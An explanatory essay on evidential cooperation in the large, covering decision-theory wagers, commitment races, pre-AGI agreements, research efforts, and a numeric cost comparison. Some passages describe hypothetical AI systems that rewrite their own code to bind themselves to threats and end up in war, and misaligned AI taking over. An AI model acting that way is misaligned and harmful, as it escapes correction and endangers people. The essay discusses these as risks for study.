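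A simpler answer is that she has good reasons not to divide her beliefs equally. She knows that at least one agent, herself, reasons as she does and has her values, and she knows of no exact opponent. Evolution probably leads creatures in many places to prefer happiness to suffering, even if they disagree about which colour to paint a room. A mind's physical make-up might also shape both how it decides and what it wants. As for agents who do the opposite of what she does, Oesterheld's covariance result limits how negatively correlated a whole population's choices can be with one another.

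Even a slight lean towards allies has a large effect. If she thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that allies outnumber opponents by a million, and a 49 per cent chance of the reverse, she should expect 20,000 more allies than opponents. If she has 1 percentage point of influence over each, about 1,770 doses are at stake under EDT. Weighted by a 1 per cent credence in EDT, this is 17.7 doses, compared with 0.99 under CDT.

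Some of these reasons strengthen the wager but weaken the case for ECL. If agents who reason like her nearly always share her values, few opponents can cancel the stakes, but she also has few partners to trade with. The point about evolution is more useful to a cooperator, since it suggests that agents with different values still share some concerns.

She may also be unable to put even a rough probability on the balance. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that deep uncertainty about acausal effects is likely to make her overall estimate deeply uncertain too. Suppose an act has an ordinary benefit of 5, and she gives acausal influence a 10 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, she can say only that the act's acausal effects lie between a loss of 1,000 and a gain of 2,000. Her overall estimate then runs from a loss of 95 to a gain of 205. She can't decide whether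 to act from that range, even though the possible acausal effects are much larger than the ordinary benefit.

### What she can still act on

The wager is most useful where the correlated agents share the relevant goal. An altruist might ignore a common project because her contribution would achieve almost nothing by itself. But if many people with the same goal are making similar decisions, her decision to contribute is evidence that more of them contribute. She can give this evidence some weight even if she strongly favours CDT, and she doesn't need to know anything about values other than her own.

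Before an agent helps other values, she needs enough confidence that her influence reaches the people who hold them. How much she needs depends on what she gives up relative to what she provides. In the example with two groups, she gives up 1 to provide 10, so she needs a 10 per cent chance that her influence is broad. If the same sacrifice provided 100, she would need only a 1 per cent chance, and if it provided 2, she would need 50 per cent.

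Someone with little confidence can therefore still look for ways to help that require unusually little sacrifice. Gloor's simplest heuristic, in the same CLR post, is little more than to do this and to avoid harming other cooperators' values for small gains. He thinks it is unlikely to go wrong, though its gains are far from the largest possible.

The stakes also make it more valuable to learn how far her influence extends, because under EDT many correlated agents would repeat a mistake in either direction. In an earlier draft of the CLR post, Gloor lists as an open question whether the overwhelming majority of agents who decide as he does also share his values. He also wants better estimates of how much agents would gain from a well-executed compromise and how much they would lose if its assumptions were false.

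## Which decisions can wait, and what each choice costs

Finding out how far one's influence extends takes time, and some decisions may not stay open that long. Before putting off a decision, an agent needs to know whether she could still act later, and whether she could undo the act if it proved a mistake.

| Decision | Can she undo it? | Will the chance come again? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a favour for a colleague with other values | Mostly | Yes |
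| Dividing distant galaxies among different values | Perhaps not | Yes, since nobody has to choose yet |
| Binding herself to a particular compromise | No | Usually |
| Shaping an AI system's attitude to other values | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

She can do her colleague a favour today and stop if she changes her mind. She can leave decisions about the galaxies to later generations, who lose nothing if she expresses no opinion. She has the clearest reason to wait when a commitment is binding, because it would prevent her from using anything she learns afterwards. Decisions about AI systems are harder, because both acting and waiting could be irreversible.

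One participant in a discussion on Dai's page of short posts argues that people are still very far from knowing which decision theory and which values are right. The most important thing for now, in this participant's view, is therefore to preserve "normative option value", which is roughly the ability to act on better answers once somebody has them.

### Binding oneself before anyone else does

Fear of what others will do can push an agent to commit herself too early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this happens to agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they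 crash.

*The Commitment Races problem* calls agents who consider only what will happen next both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, regardless of how those threats arose. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. The order in which agents learn about one another matters more than clock time, because an agent adjusts to a rival's demands once it has worked them out but can't be swayed by them before then. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

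In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. The two rules give different divisions in Treutlein's example, where three players divide a gain of 1. If two players acting as a pair have bound themselves to the rule that favours them, and the third player has bound itself to the other rule, the pair claims two thirds and the third player claims half, for a total of seven sixths.

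Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit early may make them commit before they are wise enough. He isn't reassured by how seldom people today carry out devastating threats, because an AI system might make a lifelong commitment just by altering its own code, and it might care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. But when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, which amounts to making many commitments at once, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

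Nobody has a dependable solution yet. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) assumed that an agent can resist a rival's influence by committing before it simulates the rival. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that his proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

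ECL by itself gives an agent no reason to join such a race. Distant agents can't see when she commits, so she can't pressure them by going first. Binding herself to a compromise that favours her own values is evidence that agents who reason like her are doing the same for theirs. She faces the danger only if she also deals with agents who can observe or predict her. If she commits early only because her influence might fade, she need only commit to a general aim and can correct the details later.

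### Bargains that depend on not knowing

Waiting has a downside even when nobody is racing, because people can make some bargains only while they don't know who will benefit. For example, a homeowner can't insure her house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this point to the period before AI transforms the world (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

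In its main example, the United States and China are equally likely to gain control of almost all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. If each doubling of resources is worth the same amount to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 10,000. The agreement therefore gives each side fifty times as many units as the gamble is worth.

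As the two sides learn who is likely to win, an equal split becomes harder to agree on. A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning values the gamble at about 4,000 guaranteed units, so it would still accept an equal split of 5,000. At 95 per cent, it values the gamble at about 6,300 and would refuse. The side likely to lose can still offer a larger share, but the gains from any deal shrink towards nothing as the outcome becomes certain.

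These bargains need partners who can meet and enforce the terms, whereas cooperation under ECL needs neither. But uncertainty about one's own position has the same value in both. In a comment on her own list of objections to ECL, Chi suggests that civilisations that haven't yet built advanced AI could cooperate with one another. Those that succeeded in giving AI their own values would then use some of their resources for the values of those that failed. She doesn't know whether people would have to commit to this before learning whether they will succeed. A successful civilisation with an updateless view might recognise afterwards that this had been the right policy and carry it out then.

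Forethought doesn't recommend signing every agreement early. A power that was about to win outright would have a strong reason to break its promise, and a rash agreement could do a lot of harm. Its essay suggests limiting some agreements to certain resources or giving them an expiry date, and thinking carefully about the conditions that would void them. An agent who makes early resolutions about ECL could add similar conditions, for example by resolving to give other values some weight unless she comes to believe that correlations across values are negligible. She would have to word this exception so that merely learning she is in a strong position doesn't release her.

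### AI systems that may keep the attitudes they start with

Chi and Aldred argue that ECL is urgent because of AI. People today may be able to make future AI systems more likely to engage in ECL, and they could lose this opportunity in three ways. Misaligned AI might take over. An AI might do what the people in charge of it intend, but they might not want it to consider ECL. Or an AI that shares human values might make serious mistakes when it starts reasoning about ECL, because nobody had prepared it for such an unfamiliar subject.

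The argument is strongest if later conclusions about ECL depend on where thinkers start. The Manifund proposal from Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen (the Chi of Chi and Aldred) gives several reasons to expect this. They argue that the work is urgent and that people can't wait until AI can help with it. They mainly worry that AI systems will come to favour CDT by accident. Most multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error, produces CDT-like behaviour. AI companies may not notice, because they don't think much about decision theory, or they may prefer such systems because they are easier to control.

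Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the leaning. Suppose an agent that follows CDT designs a successor to play the game against a near copy in a separate room. A successor that gives would forgo 1 without affecting the copy's choice, so the agent builds one that takes. The near copy does the same. Both agents are content with their way of deciding and pass it on, so each side ends up with 1 when both could have had 10.

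Early AI systems could also influence what people think about decision theory. Most people know little about it and have no firm views, and they can consult a chatbot much more easily than an expert. If the chatbot leans towards CDT, they may come to favour it too, and may then build more AI systems that lean the same way.

AI developers could try to influence other things besides ECL. Finnveden suggests keeping spite and an unwillingness to compromise out of an AI's values. He also suggests Bostrom's idea of "value porosity" as a candidate. The Manifund team hopes that porous values would make an unaligned AI more willing to trade with agents who partly share human values. Finnveden would also try to prevent bad decisions that AI systems might make early on, which are easier to affect because they come soonest after anything people do now.

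A misaligned AI that took ECL seriously might treat humanity better. *Implications of ECL* gives the example of an AI leaving people a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing them. But ECL would give the AI a reason to do this only if some distant agents particularly wanted civilisations like ours to survive, and preferred that to other uses of the same resources. The AI might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them, which would be good for anyone who shares those civilisations' values. Finnveden nevertheless finds it very difficult to tell which changes to a misaligned AI would do more good than harm. Preventing spite looks safer than most changes, because few people would want a spiteful AI, whatever they think about decision theory.

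### Dai's reply and Chi's answer

Wei Dai replied to this argument for urgency that he doubted people would solve decision theory in time, and would prefer to have a philosophically competent AI finish it. Chi largely agreed, and her answer is mostly about how to stop accidents of training from settling the matter first. Researchers can test how an AI's views on decision theory change under different conditions, and whether its competence in the subject keeps pace with its other abilities. If training gives it a particular leaning, they can try to correct for that. They may also be more confident about what an AI should do in one decision problem than about any complete theory. Chi had no complete theory to recommend, but she thought the right one probably wasn't CDT.

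For an AI that people don't control, she suggests trying to give it values with diminishing returns, so that each additional unit of resources matters less to it and it loses less by sharing. She also suggests making AI aware early on that some actions might weaken its correlation with other agents, so that it considers ECL before taking them. But she acknowledges that correlation may not work this way, or that any weakening may be negligible.

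Both want competent AI, but they disagree about how strongly to push it towards a particular view beforehand. The Manifund team says it wants humans and AI systems to reflect carefully before any naive view becomes fixed. Yet it also wants to reduce "spurious" leanings towards CDT, and somebody has to judge which leanings are spurious. The team acknowledges that CDT has serious defenders. Training an AI to examine its own assumptions would be less risky than training it to reject CDT, although it might not remove a leaning the AI already has.

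Dai's plan also depends on there being an answer for competent AI to find. DiGiovanni doubts that intelligent agents will all settle on one, and especially that AI systems would do so in time for the most important decisions. People may therefore have to adapt an AI's way of deciding to their own goals, as they try to do with its values. DiGiovanni wants to know which commitments by early AI systems would probably be bad, so that he can advise against them. Ruling out a few dangerous commitments requires much less than a finished theory, so it is a more realistic aim for research with a deadline.

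Chi and Aldred also report a rough estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building an appropriate AI might be 20 per cent as valuable as building an AI aligned with human values, and 20 per cent as tractable, though he later thought both figures too low. If the two projects compete for the same people, ECL work could still be a poor use of their time. Christiano also wondered whether anyone could build such an AI without first learning how to align one.

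### How much research is under way

Whether research can finish in time depends partly on how many people work on it. CLR, where much of this research began, lists nine works on ECL from 2023, but ECL is not among its current priorities.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still works on related dangers, and its April 2026 research agenda aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. CLR points out that the ability to make credible commitments could help, since one AI could promise to cooperate if and only if the other had made the same promise. But the same ability could let several parties lock in demands that can't all be met.

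The Manifund team said it knew of nobody else working even close to full-time on AI systems' decision theory. It raised \$80,050 in five donations, according to Nguyen's Manifund page. Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, praised the team but worried that the subject is extremely hard to think about. He thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress, and he wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm.

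The team has since put much of its effort into making AI a better research assistant. In a progress update, Nguyen explains that research on acausal interactions is largely conceptual reasoning, with no known answers to check work against. The team wants AI systems to be able to help with this reasoning as early as possible. It has also drafted 10 to 15 posts that introduce the field.

Two collections of test questions have come out of this work. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes the first, which is on decision theory. It has 407 questions that test how well AI systems reason about near copies of themselves and predictions of their behaviour. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked them all. Another 130 measure the systems' attitudes. The second collection contains 560 positions on contested subjects and 1,461 expert-rated arguments against them. Epoch AI, which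 tracks AI progress, attributes it to a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper writes that posts properly arguing the case for this kind of work are still to come.

Such tests may speed up research on ECL, but they don't answer its open questions. An AI can understand EDT and CDT without knowing which is right, or how strongly an agent's decisions correlate with those of distant agents who have different values.

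### A comparison of the costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes the choice between acting and doing research. Suppose an agent could spend several years persuading AI developers to make their systems more considerate of other values. This costs 10, which is what she would have achieved for her own values in that time. If her correlation with agents who have other values is strong enough, she can expect matching acts elsewhere to return 30. Otherwise she gets nothing back. If $p$ is the probability that the correlation is strong enough, acting now is worth

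$$30p - 10.$$

Alternatively, she could first spend 1 on research that shows whether the correlation is strong enough. The research has a one-in-two chance of finishing before the opportunity passes. If it finishes in time and the answer is yes, she acts and gains 20. The research is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot p\cdot 20 - 1 = 10p - 1.$$

She could also do a small favour for agents with other values, giving up 1 and getting back 6 if the correlation is strong enough. The table compares these choices at two values of $p$.

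| Choice | Net value at $p = 0.2$ | Net value at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | −4 | +5 |
| Research first | +1 | +4 |
| Research first, if learning halves the return | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Do a small favour | +0.2 | +2 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |

When $p$ is 0.2, acting now loses 4 on average, because she gives up 10 by her own values and can expect only 6 in return. Research does better because she gives up the 10 only after learning that she will get more back. When $p$ is 0.5, acting now is slightly better than research, and if she changes nothing, she misses an expected gain of 5.

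Acting now is better than doing the research first whenever $p$ is above 0.45. If the research were certain to finish in time, $p$ would have to be above 0.9. The case for acting now therefore depends heavily on whether the opportunity is about to pass, and someone who can shape AI systems just as well in ten years should nearly always do the research first. Research is also pointless if the deadline is too close. If the research had only a one-in-four chance of finishing in time, it would be worth nothing when $p$ is 0.2.

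Research can also reduce the return by weakening her influence over the agents she studies. If it halves the return, the small favour is better than research at both probabilities. But she can often do both. When $p$ is 0.2 and her research doesn't weaken her influence, she can expect to gain 1.2 from doing both.

None of the sources gives a value for $p$, but Oesterheld and DiGiovanni would clearly choose different ones. According to Chi and Aldred, Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. In the example, an agent who acts now when $p$ is 0.5 spends 10 and can expect 15 back. That is a ratio of 1.5, roughly the bottom of Oesterheld's range. DiGiovanni, who expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values, would presumably choose a much lower $p$.

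The example so far assumes that a mistake wastes only the effort. Suppose that acting when the correlation is too weak would also leave AI systems with a harmful attitude that nobody could correct, bringing the total loss to 40. When $p$ is 0.5, acting now would then lose 10 on average. Doing the research first would still be worth 4, because she would act only if she learned that the correlation was strong enough.

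The result can also reverse if progress might do harm, as Larsen worries. Suppose that when the correlation is strong enough, there is still a one-in-four chance that her work with developers backfires and she loses 30 instead of gaining 30. The average return in that case falls from 30 to 15, and acting now loses 2.5 on average when $p$ is 0.5. To guard against this loss, she would have to research both the correlation and whether the changes she wants in AI systems would help anyone.
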